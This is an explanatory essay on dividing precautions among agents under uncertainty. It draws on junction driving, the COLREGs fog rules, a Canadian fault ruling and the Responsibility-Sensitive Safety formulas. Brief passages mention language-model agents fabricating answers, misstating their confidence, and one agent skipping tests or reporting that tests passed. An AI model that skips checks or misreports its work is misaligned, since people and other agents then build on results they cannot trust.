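# Must each AI agent in a shared environment become more cautious when conditions are uncertain?

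## What does it mean for an agent to adjust its caution?

Two automated cars approach the same junction on different roads, and a wall at the corner blocks each car's sensors from detecting the other. Each car can keep its speed and save a few seconds, or slow down enough to stop for whatever appears from behind the wall. Whether they crash depends on both choices. If one car moves very slowly, the other may drive too fast without causing a crash, but if both drive fast, they avoid a crash only if they happen to reach the junction at different times.

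The junction is one example of a general problem. Ships meet in fog, warehouse robots meet at the ends of aisles, and programs built on language models edit files that other programs are editing at the same time. These are all *agents*, systems that choose their own actions, with or without a human operator. They act in a *shared environment*, where one agent's actions change the risk to the others. A *precaution* is an action that takes time or other resources and lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as slowing down, checking or stopping. An agent adjusts its caution by taking more precaution as conditions get worse and less as they improve.

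Deciding how cautious to be is hard because precautions have drawbacks. If they had none, an agent would always take every precaution. How much precaution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, and that the same kind of failure can justify very different safeguards in different settings.

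Words like "duty" have a different meaning when the agent is a machine, because a car cannot owe anything to anyone in the way that a driver can. Saying that an automated car has a duty to slow down means that its behaviour must meet a requirement, and that some person or company is responsible when it doesn't. Reid and colleagues compare this to the way managers are responsible for what their staff do.

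### What the agent is unsure of

At the wall, both cars' sensors may be working perfectly, but there is *occlusion*, which means that an object blocks a sensor's view and may hide another road user. Fog, glare and missing data can also cause *degraded visibility*, in which an agent can observe less than it normally does. The natural precaution for a car is to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see.

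A software agent is in a similar position when another agent has changed a file since the first agent read it, or is preparing to change it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their use of agents, found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. But agents working for different people in the same organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A cautious agent rereads the file just before writing to it and keeps the edit small.

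An agent may also have a clear view and misread it. A car with a misaligned camera, for example, may register an empty road where there is a cyclist. This is *degraded reliability*, in which the agent's components, or the information it receives, are wrong more often than normal. Slowing down helps less here. It makes a collision less severe, but a car that never registers the cyclist will not brake at any speed. A second, independent source of information helps more. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced a mathematical model of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calls for at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object. When the subsystems disagree, the car can enter a *fallback state*, a safer state defined in advance by its designers, such as standing at the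 roadside.

For agents built on language models, the unreliable part is often the reasoning. According to Reid and colleagues, such models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in the wording of an instruction and frequently misstate how confident they are. Misstated confidence is a particular problem for an agent that sets its caution by its own confidence, because that confidence may be wrong when the reasoning is wrong. The agent needs an external check, such as running tests or comparing a claim with the document cited to support it. Asking a second agent of the same design is a weaker check than it looks, because both may have the same flaw.

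Engineers often treat blocked views and faulty perception separately. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, a paper on planning for hidden vehicles, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) assume that the car correctly detects and tracks everything within its line of sight. This is a sensible way to isolate one problem, but a real car can have a wall blocking its view and dirt on its lens at the same time.

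Now suppose there is no wall. The first car can see the second approaching a stop sign, and its sensors work, but it doesn't know whether the second car will stop. It can leave more room, or hold back until the other has visibly slowed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require something similar when one car cannot tell which route another will take. It must respond properly to every possibility. A software agent faces the same kind of uncertainty when another agent reports that the tests have passed. How far it should rely on the report depends on its grounds for trusting the other agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where trust rests on common ownership of all the agents, settings where it rests on a framework that several organisations have agreed to, and open environments where an agent must verify its counterpart or do without trust.

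One of these uncertainties can replace another. Nyberg and colleagues mention radio links that could let vehicles share information about areas some of them cannot see. With such a link the wall matters much less, but each car now depends on the other's sensors and software, and on the other not deliberately sending false information. That may well be an improvement, but it does not remove the need for caution.

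An agent working in a file system can be more cautious by making its actions easier to reverse. It can work on a copy, keep the old version, or propose a change and leave it to someone else to apply. Slowing down, the obvious precaution on a road, gives little protection here because a deletion does the same damage whether the agent hesitated for one second or ten. Reversibility matters more the worse an agent is at repairing its own mistakes, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that leading systems still struggled with.

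An agent that is uncertain can also ask a human. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person an agent works for should set its "escalation conditions" in advance. These conditions, which include tripwires and uncertainty thresholds, determine when the agent must hand a matter back to a human. The paper's example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Asking her about every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the conditions have to pick out the few that need her attention.

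Finally, an agent can stop. Stopping is often safe, but the most cautious action depends on the situation the agent is already in. A car that stops in the middle of a junction becomes an obstacle, and an agent that stops halfway through renaming something in forty files leaves the codebase broken.

### Duty before harm and blame after it

Suppose both cars race past the wall at full speed and miss each other by a second. Nobody is harmed, so there is no accident to blame anyone for, but both cars failed to do what they should have done. A car can also do everything right and still get hit by another.

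*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs, from backward-looking responsibility, which is accountability for something that has occurred. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, draw a related distinction for agents in a game, where forward responsibility concerns an outcome along all possible courses of play and backward responsibility only the course the players took.

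A new regulation for automated vehicles sets a requirement that applies before any harm occurs. UN News (2026) reported in June that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the standard as a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer that cannot demonstrate this level of performance fails the requirement even if none of its cars has ever been in a collision.

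*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting (2024)* notes that nobody can settle responsibility for an outcome until it has occurred, so an agent cannot use it to pick a strategy. The agent can instead predict which outcomes it might be responsible for under each plan, given what the others might do, and choose a plan accordingly. Whether this produces good behaviour depends on what the agent can be blamed for. An agent that only tries to avoid blame has no reason to brake for a reckless driver if it is blameless whenever someone else broke the rules first, but it does have a reason if it shares the blame for harm it could have prevented.

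Writers on the subject define blame differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a car responsible for an accident if it failed to make the *proper response*, the braking or steering required once a situation has become dangerous. They concede that blocked views can leave a crash with no clear culprit. For example, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, whose view was blocked, hits the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved had been careless, but that car was not in the collision. Baum and colleagues instead hold the person who sets an AI agent to work answerable for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

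Establishing who caused a crash therefore does not determine what each car should have done beforehand. Even if the second car deserves all the blame for speeding past the wall, the first may still have had a duty to slow down.

### Four ways to divide the precaution

The simplest arrangement gives every agent the same duty. *California Vehicle Code 22350 / 22352* forbids any person to drive faster than is reasonable given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A more specific provision covers junctions like the one behind the wall, if they have no stop signs, yield signs or traffic signals. It sets a default limit of 15 miles an hour when a driver within 100 feet of the junction cannot see clearly for 100 feet along every road that enters it. At that speed a car takes about four and a half seconds to cover 100 feet, compared with a little over two seconds at 30 miles an hour. Because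 the duty is shared, the two drivers don't need to agree or communicate; each only needs to know that their own view is blocked. The drawback is that both take precautions even when one careful driver would have been enough.

A second arrangement gives one agent priority. The car on the main road carries on and the other waits, so one car bears most of the delay. This works as long as both cars apply the same rule and the one without priority obeys it. In driving, a car with priority must usually still be careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that "right of way is given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to do so. Nyberg and colleagues likewise hold that, whatever the right-of-way rules, everyone at a junction with a blocked view has a *duty of care*, which means they must take reasonable care in acts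 that could harm others.

Another possibility is to place the duty on whichever agent can avoid the harm with the least burden. If one vehicle is a loaded lorry coming downhill and the other is a small car on level ground, stopping is less of a burden for the small car. Among software agents, the duty might fall on the one that already holds a backup, or the one that can run the tests in a few seconds. In principle, this achieves the same safety with less burden. But a car that cannot see round the wall does not know whether a lorry is there, let alone how hard it would be for the lorry to stop, so somebody would have to assign the duty in advance, by category of agent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that rules could assume harder braking and a shorter response time from a robotic car than from a human driver. However, they divide the work by ability, and the more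 capable agent is not always the one least burdened by the precaution.

The last arrangement is a reserve duty, which arises only when another agent fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include the rule, "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." A car that has done nothing wrong must therefore brake or steer away from one drifting into its lane if it can do so safely. A software agent that finds another agent has skipped the tests has a comparable duty to run them itself before building on the result. An agent can fulfil this duty only if it notices the failure in time, and the duty may encourage careless agents to leave the work to others.

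These approaches can be combined. A single road junction can have a speed limit for everybody, priority for one route and a duty to brake when the other driver makes a mistake.

### Two difficulties

Whatever the arrangement, a careful agent may be unable to make up for a careless one. To see past the wall, the first car may have to push its nose into the second car's path. Even if it does this slowly, the second car could be going fast enough to arrive before either can react, and crawling keeps the first car in the junction longer. The first car can be sure of its safety only if the second stays below some speed, which the first can't control. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a busy highway with other cars on every side. Nothing it does can ensure that none of them hits it, and the only way never to be in that position is to stay in the parking lot. Similarly, a software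 agent can check every file it reads and still lose its work because another agent has permission to delete the folder.

The other difficulty is that many careful agents may block one another. If each car at the wall needs proof that the road is clear before it moves, both may stop short of the junction and wait for proof they can't get because of the wall. Two software agents can get stuck in the same way when each waits for the other to confirm an edit before making its own. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco, driverless taxis came to a standstill at junctions whose lights had gone out.

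If designers make every agent more cautious to allow for careless ones, a standstill becomes more likely. Reducing caution to keep things moving leaves each agent with a smaller safety margin when another fails.

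## What do the rules for ships and cars require when visibility is poor?

When two ships can see each other, the rules usually require one to get out of the way and the other to keep its course and speed. When fog hides them from each other, both must act to avoid a collision. Road law has no formal rule that changes drivers' duties in this way, but a Canadian court reached a similar result for a junction where neither driver could see the other.

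The rules for ships are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. They date from 1972 and apply to every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. *COLREG*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization, lists 41 rules. Only a handful set out what each ship must do when two ships approach each other.

### Duties in any weather

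Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a look-out at all times, by sight, by hearing and by any other suitable means on board. A crew with radar must therefore use it in addition to looking and listening.

Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can take effective action to avoid a collision and can stop within a distance that suits the conditions. The rule gives no figure, but the current edition, *COLREG* (2026), lists factors that the crew must consider, including visibility, traffic, how quickly the vessel can stop and turn, the wind, sea and current, nearby hazards, and the depth of the hull compared with the depth of the water. At night the crew must also consider background light, such as lights on shore.

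Crews of vessels with working radar have six more factors to consider, four of which concern its limits. For example, waves and weather interfere with radar, and it may not pick up small boats or ice in time. Radar detects ships further away than eyesight alone, so it can justify a higher speed, but only if the crew allow for what it misses.

The duty to keep a safe speed in clear weather was new in 1972. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1973), the previous rules, from 1960, called for moderate speed in fog and left speed in clear weather to ordinary good seamanship.

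Under Rule 7, a crew that cannot tell whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is, and must not draw conclusions from scanty information, "especially scanty radar information". One test is to take the compass bearing of an approaching vessel several times. If the bearing hardly changes, the crew must assume a risk of collision. Under Rule 8, any avoiding action must be early and large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice. If a ship changes course by only two degrees at a time, the other crew can't tell that it is taking action, even if the action is correct.

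### Priority when ships can see each other

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, a British government body, printed the COLREGs in *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses in clear weather, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way. Rule 16 requires this *give-way* vessel to take early and substantial action, and Rule 17 requires the other, the *stand-on* vessel, to keep its course and speed.

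Standing on is a duty that a crew may not waive out of politeness. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a vessel on a steady course is easy to avoid, whereas two vessels that both change course may collide. The COLREGs give both vessels the same duty in one clear-weather case. When two motor vessels meet head-on, Rule 14 requires each to turn to starboard, so that they pass left side to left side. This works because the same instruction suits both vessels. That instruction would help two crossing vessels much less, since they approach from different angles.

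The stand-on vessel must at first hold its course. It may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, according to the text in the North of England P&I Association's *Rule 17* (2016). It must act once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision on its own.

The United States uses much the same wording on its inland waters, and FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* gives two further provisions. First, a motor vessel that uses its permission to act early in a crossing should, if it can, avoid turning to port (left) for a vessel on its port side. The late give-way vessel will probably turn to starboard to pass behind, so a turn to port would take the stand-on vessel into the same water. Second, the give-way vessel must still keep out of the way, even after its failure to do so has triggered the stand-on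 vessel's reserve duty.

The middle stage is a compromise, because a stand-on vessel that acts too soon abandons the steady course the other crew were relying on, while one that waits too long may run out of room. The U.S. Coast Guard explained at the time that the 1972 rules allowed the stand-on vessel to act somewhat earlier than before.

Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances. The rule also allows a vessel to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. An officer who held course into an avoidable collision could not cite Rule 17 as a defense. But the exception for immediate danger is narrow, and an officer cannot use it merely because another arrangement seems more convenient.

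### Rule 19 removes the priority

Rule 19 applies to vessels that are not in sight of one another in or near an area of restricted visibility. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 369 (M+F)* (2024), a guidance note for ships' officers, states that there are no stand-on or give-way vessels in fog. A crew that detects another vessel by radar alone must work out whether the two are at risk of colliding or will come dangerously close. If so, both crews must take avoiding action in ample time.

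Vessels with special priority also lose it in fog. In clear weather, most other vessels must keep clear of a boat that is fishing or a ship that is laying a cable. In fog, the fishing boat and the cable ship must take avoiding action themselves, although others should still allow for their limited ability to manoeuvre. Whatever the weather, a small boat must still not get in the way of a large ship that can navigate safely only inside a narrow channel, which seems sensible because the large ship has no more room in fog than in clear weather.

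Two vessels that cannot see each other might turn into each other's path and collide. Rule 19 reduces this danger by restricting turns. As far as possible, a vessel must not turn to port to avoid another that is ahead of its beam (the line straight out from its side), unless it is overtaking that vessel. Two ships that meet nearly head-on and both decide to turn will therefore tend to turn to starboard, away from each other. A vessel must also avoid turning towards another that is level with it or behind it.

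According to the study guide *Rule 19*, which reproduces the rule's full text, a vessel that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must also slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless its crew has established that there is no risk of collision. If necessary, it must stop. The U.S. Coast Guard noted that the 1960 rules required a vessel in this position to stop its engines. A ship cannot steer without speed through the water, so the newer rule helps the crew keep control.

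Because both ships have the duty, one can still prevent a collision if the other is careless, but not if both are. In 2020 the cargo ship *Talis* and the fishing vessel *Achieve* collided in fog off Tynemouth. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency records that neither kept a proper look-out, sounded the required signals or took avoiding action. Four years earlier, a ferry leaving the Humber had collided with a historic motor launch. The ferry's radar had detected the launch, but the crew did not track it effectively. The ferry was also going too fast and sounding no signals, and the launch had defective navigation equipment.

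These accidents show that one ship can't count on another to be careful, but they can't show how often Rule 19 prevents a collision, because the agency chose them as lessons for officers. The note also cites a 2003 survey in which many officers did not fully understand the COLREGs or follow them properly.

### Stopping within the distance that is clear

For drivers, the nearest equivalent to safe speed is the *assured clear distance* rule, which requires a driver to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Courts developed the rule as part of the ordinary duty of care, and several American states, including Ohio, Michigan and Texas, have written it into statute. A lorry driver using dipped headlights can see about 250 feet ahead, which allows a speed of about 52 miles an hour on a dry road with good tyres. In fog, the driver can't see as far and must slow down accordingly.

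The rule sets an upper limit on speed, and a driver who keeps to it may still be driving too fast for other reasons. It works best for things already in the road, such as a fallen tree or a stationary car. Two cars that meet on a single-track lane will collide if each needs the whole of its view to stop. At a blind junction, the road ahead may be clear for half a mile while a wall hides the side road, so the assured distance can be shorter than the visible distance wherever traffic may come in from the side.

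Many courts make an exception for a driver when something enters the clear space too suddenly for anyone to react, but they disagree about which emergencies count. A driver on a main road may also usually assume that crossing traffic will wait when the law requires it to, unless the driver has reason to know that it won't.

*Lutley v. Southern* (2011), a decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, describes a Vancouver collision that tested that assumption in a case where neither driver could see the other. One driver stopped at a stop sign and then set off across the six-lane Oak Street. Stationary traffic in the middle lanes hid the far kerb lane from her. A second driver was coming down that lane towards a flashing green light, past the stationary cars on her left. The two cars collided as the first was leaving the junction.

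Both drivers took some precautions. The crossing driver tried to make eye contact with the stopped drivers, and she accelerated, which the trial judge took as an attempt to spend less time in danger. The other driver noticed that the cars beside her weren't moving although the light had changed. She took her foot off the accelerator and opened her window to listen for screeching tyres, but she didn't brake until the other car was in front of her, too late to stop in time. Neither driver could tell from these precautions whether another car was coming. The trial judge pointed out that eye contact was useless with a driver the crossing driver couldn't see.

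The trial judge put 60% of the fault on the crossing driver and 40% on the other. Two of the three appeal judges upheld this. They thought that each driver could claim a right of way under the statute, but that the division of fault did not depend on right of way. Both drivers had entered the last lane without knowing whether it was safe, and neither had taken the care the situation called for.

The third judge gave more weight to the right of way. In his view the crossing driver had it, because she had stopped at the sign and no car was then close enough to be an immediate hazard. The other driver was overtaking stationary cars on the right and had a statutory duty to approach a flashing green light ready to stop. He would have put 85% of the fault on the overtaking driver and 15% on the crossing driver, despite her right of way, because she had not slowed down for a new risk, an apparently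 empty lane that she could not see along.

All three judges expected some caution from both drivers but disagreed about how far priority should reduce it. The majority's reasoning resembles Rule 19, but it is a weak basis for a rule of equal duty because the two judges asked only whether the trial judge's division was reasonable. They said an even split or the reverse of his figures might also have been reasonable.

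The judges were also unsure which action would have been safest. The trial judge thought it would probably have been safer to cross slowly, one lane at a time. The dissenting judge accepted that the crossing driver might then have seen the other car, but said that slowing could have exposed her to a more serious collision.

### Does fog require a shared duty?

The usual argument for a shared duty is that priority works only if both parties know who has it. In clear weather each crew can see the other ship, or its lights at night, and both normally agree on who has priority. Under the COLREGs, a crew that is unsure must often assume the less convenient answer. For example, a vessel in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and keep clear. If both crews are unsure and both assume that they must give way, the result is much like the shared duty under Rule 19.

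But ships can detect more in fog now than they could in 1972. Radar shows where another ship is and how it is moving, and many ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Two well-equipped ships in fog could often work out which has the other on its starboard side. The COLREGs could, in principle, have kept the priority in those cases.

The stronger reason for dropping the stand-on role is that a stand-on vessel's crew holds course because they expect the other crew to have detected them and to agree on which vessel must give way. In fog they often cannot confirm this. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns that radar may miss yachts and other small craft, and that AIS data from pleasure boats may be limited and out of date. Investigators of a 2018 collision in fog near Gibraltar between a container ship and a gas carrier found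 that the crews had relied too much on AIS and radio conversations.

The reserve duty in Rule 17 is also harder to use in fog, because it depends on noticing in time that the other vessel has failed to act. In clear weather an officer can watch a ship's bow and see that it isn't turning. On radar the officer has to track the ship for a while before a change of course becomes clear. The ships get closer in the meantime, so it is safer for both to act from the start.

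This reasoning assumes that neither ship can see the other. But fog often comes in patches, so one crew may see a ship whose crew cannot see them. Suppose ship A is heading north in sunshine and ship B is to its right, heading west inside a fog bank that hides A from B's crew. A's crew see B on their right, conclude that they must give way, and turn right to pass behind it. B's crew follow Rule 19 and slow down, so B is still in the space that A's crew planned to pass through.

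Under the agency's guidance, a crew that can see another vessel and hears it sounding fog signals should assume that the vessel cannot see them and is following Rule 19. They should expect it to manoeuvre even if it appears to be the stand-on vessel, make their own action large enough to notice, and keep checking that it is working. Both ships still have to be careful, but the one that can see must also allow for the fact that the other cannot.

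### Terms without numbers

An experienced officer can apply terms such as "safe speed" and "ample time" without definitions, but a program needs a figure or a way to calculate one. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency states that no absolute figure for safe speed is possible, because safe speed must remain under review as conditions change. The same ship handles differently when full than when empty. The distance at which two ships count as dangerously close varies for similar reasons, and the agency requires the ship's master or company to tell officers how much room to leave.

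To apply part of Rule 6, a program can calculate a speed at which the ship could stop in time, using the ship's load, the state of the sea and the range at which its sensors reliably detect a small boat. Somebody still has to decide how small a boat to plan for and how much margin to add, so two manufacturers could choose differently and both claim that their ships comply.

Verma, Varghese and colleagues point out in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* that the COLREGs give no general ranking for cases where several duties conflict, although courts and sailors recognise one in practice. They propose a decision tree for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The ship would first check whether there is immediate danger, in which case Rule 2 allows any proportionate action. It would then check whether either vessel has a special status, whether visibility is restricted,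 and whether the ships are in a channel, and only after that classify the encounter as overtaking, head-on or crossing.

Some of the rules are easy to encode. Rule 13 treats a vessel as overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. Verma and colleagues divide the directions around a ship into 32 sectors and assign the 13 rearmost to overtaking, which matches the angle in the rule. For fog, their tree applies Rule 19 when visibility is at or below a limit, but the COLREGs do not set one. Two ships approaching each other would follow different duties if visibility were just above the limit for one and just below it for the other.

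The definitions also assume a human observer. Vessels are in sight of one another only when one "can be observed visually from the other", and restricted visibility comes from fog, mist, snow, heavy rain, sandstorms or similar causes. A camera failure does not closely resemble any of these. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency considers a remotely operated ship that loses all its outside cameras on a clear day but can still steer. Its operator might apply Rule 19, the rule for restricted visibility, while nearby crews who can see the ship apply the clear-weather rules.

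Better sensors can cause the same mismatch. If a thermal camera shows a ferry through mist, the wording does not make clear whether the ferry has been "observed visually", and designers of ships built under the 2026 code for autonomous ships will have to decide. A program that counts the ferry as in sight might conclude that its own ship should keep its course and speed. The ferry's officer, who sees only mist, would be following Rule 19 and might slow down or turn. The autonomous ship would do better to assume that the ferry cannot see it and be ready to manoeuvre too.

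## How much caution does a blocked view call for?

An automated car's program can easily calculate its stopping distance, but deciding what the car should be ready to stop for is harder. The car will eventually hit something if it prepares only for what it can see, but if it prepares for anything that could be behind a wall, it will never get past the wall.

Nyberg and colleagues list three collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which a large vehicle hid another road user from a driverless Waymo car. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a car turning left. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assigned no blame. The human road users did not avoid the collisions either.

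The best-known attempt to put numbers on this kind of caution is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their starting point is that nobody could drive while preparing for the very worst that everyone else might do. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about one another, and RSS writes such assumptions down as limits on speed, acceleration and response time. It has five rules:

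1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

### How much room to leave behind another car

Suppose the car in front brakes hard without warning. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, though perhaps less hard. Under RSS, the gap between them is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The smallest safe gap is

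$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

where

- $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- $b$ is the least braking the rear car will apply after that;
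- $B$ is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers about 10 m before it brakes and 55 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m. The safe gap is therefore about 40 m, or two seconds of driving.

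On a wet road, the rear car may be able to brake at only 3 m/s². If it still assumes the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe gap grows to about 59 m. The front car is on the same wet road, and if its hardest braking fell to 6 m/s², 50 m would be enough. But the rear car can't inspect the front car's tyres or brakes, so it is more careful to keep assuming 8 m/s².

Two cars driving toward each other both need room to stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances together. It requires harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

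### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

Under RSS, two cars are in a dangerous situation when the gap between them is smaller than the safe gap. This can be true even if no crash is imminent, since the cars can drive for miles at the same speed with too little room between them.

Once the situation is dangerous, each car must make a proper response. During its response time, the rear car may keep driving but must not accelerate by more than $a$. After that, it must brake by at least $b$ until the gap is safe or it has stopped. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $B$.

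The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. On a single lane, a car that has not yet set off has not hit the car in front, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. A later collision can happen only after the gap becomes too small. At the moment it does, the rear car has just enough room to respond late, brake gently and still stop in time, because the formula defines a safe gap that way. The rear car therefore gets through the dangerous period without a collision, and by the end of it either the gap is safe again or the car is standing still and waiting until it is. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous period.

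A program that follows the rules only has to check the current gap and respond properly. It doesn't have to look far into the future, because the proof covers what happens later.

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The safe sideways gap leaves room for each car to drift towards the other during its response time and then straighten up. The proper response depends on which gap became too small last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, the response is to stop the drift. When one car is directly behind another, the response is to brake.

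Under RSS, a car works out its response to every other car separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This is possible because RSS never requires a car to speed up for another approaching from behind. Otherwise, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

The proof depends on every car staying within the limits. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the limit is 8, the rear car may hit it despite following every rule.

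### Junctions and right of way

These definitions need some changes where two roads cross. Relative to the main road, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways very fast towards the traffic. If drivers on the main road treated it like a car drifting out of its lane, they would have to slow down for every vehicle approaching from the side.

RSS uses priority to solve this. As long as the car on the side road can still stop before the junction, even if it accelerates during its response time, the situation is safe and the car on the main road can drive normally. If the car on the side road passes the point where it could stop, it must brake.

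When the car without priority is already nearer to the crossing point, the situation is still safe if the car on the main road has room to stop behind it. If that room runs out, the car on the main road has to brake. This allows cars to merge in dense traffic, where they could never leave a side road if they had to wait for the main road to be empty.

Pedestrians also have routes and priorities. When a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, an approaching car with a green light may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

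### How fast a car can go with a limited view

So far, each car has been able to see the other. On a bend or just before a crest, a car sees only a certain length of clear road and has to be able to stop within it. This is the assured-clear-distance rule that courts apply to human drivers. In the same symbols, with $v$ for the car's speed and $s$ for the distance it can see,

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le s$$

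The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts braking, and the second is the braking distance. The rule is the RSS formula for a stationary car in front, without the allowance for acceleration during the response time.

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car with 30 m of view may drive at about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). With 15 m of view, it may drive at about 9.1 m/s (33 km/h). Halving the view reduces the permitted speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond may drive at only about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) with 30 m of view.

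The timing of the slowdown also matters. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 15 m/s approaching a crest where its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it could stop within 15 m only if it was travelling at about 11 m/s or less.

Nyberg and colleagues tried three planners. The first accounted only for what was visible, stayed close to the target speed, and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second had a safety filter, a program that overrides the plan if something hidden could cause a collision. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked as hard as in an emergency, whether or not a car was beyond the crest. When the road was empty, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter overrode the plan again. The third, which they propose, accounts in advance for the shrinking view.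 It slowed gradually before the crest and could still stop for the stationary car.

The simulation had a single lane and the planner was given the shape of the road, so it is weak evidence about busy streets. Both the filter and the proposed planner avoided the stationary car, but the planner slowed down earlier, which would give a driver behind much more warning.

At a blind junction, traffic can also enter from the side. California's speed limit there is 15 miles an hour (6.7 m/s), about half the speed the formula allows for 100 feet (30 m) of clear road ahead.

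### What could be behind the wall

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first consider the most careful assumption a car could make, that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Suppose a car is waiting to join a main road, and a building on the corner blocks its view beyond 40 m. However slowly it edges out, a car just beyond that point could be going too fast to stop, so under this assumption the waiting car would never be able to go.

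RSS solves this by limiting the speed that the waiting car has to prepare for. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as in the following-distance example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs just under 40 m to stop. If the waiting car may assume that hidden traffic goes no faster than 15 m/s, it can pull out when the visible road is empty. A hidden car travelling at 20 m/s would need about 65 m to stop and might hit the car pulling out. RSS classes this as an *unreasonable situation*, which the waiting car does not have to plan for.

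The limit also creates a duty for the other driver. If cars at the corner may assume that hidden traffic travels at no more than 15 m/s, a car on the main road must not endanger them by driving past faster than that, even though it has priority and can't see whether anyone is waiting. Both cars must be careful, but not necessarily equally. RSS allows a higher assumed speed on the road with priority, whereas Rule 19 removes priority between ships that cannot see each other.

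RSS also limits the sideways speed that a car must assume for hidden road users. A car passing a parked bus may assume that any car hidden behind the bus will pull out slowly, because a driver whom others can't see should make sure of being seen first. Without that assumption, traffic would have to slow down a great deal for every parked bus.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also let a passing car assume that a child behind a parked car won't jump out in front of it. This is harder to accept, because a small child can't be expected to think about who can see them. A child running at 2 m/s from 1 m to the side of the car's path is in front of the car after half a second, which is the car's whole response time. Only a lower speed or a wider gap, chosen before the child appears, would help. Whether RSS requires either depends on the sideways speed someone has entered for hidden pedestrians.

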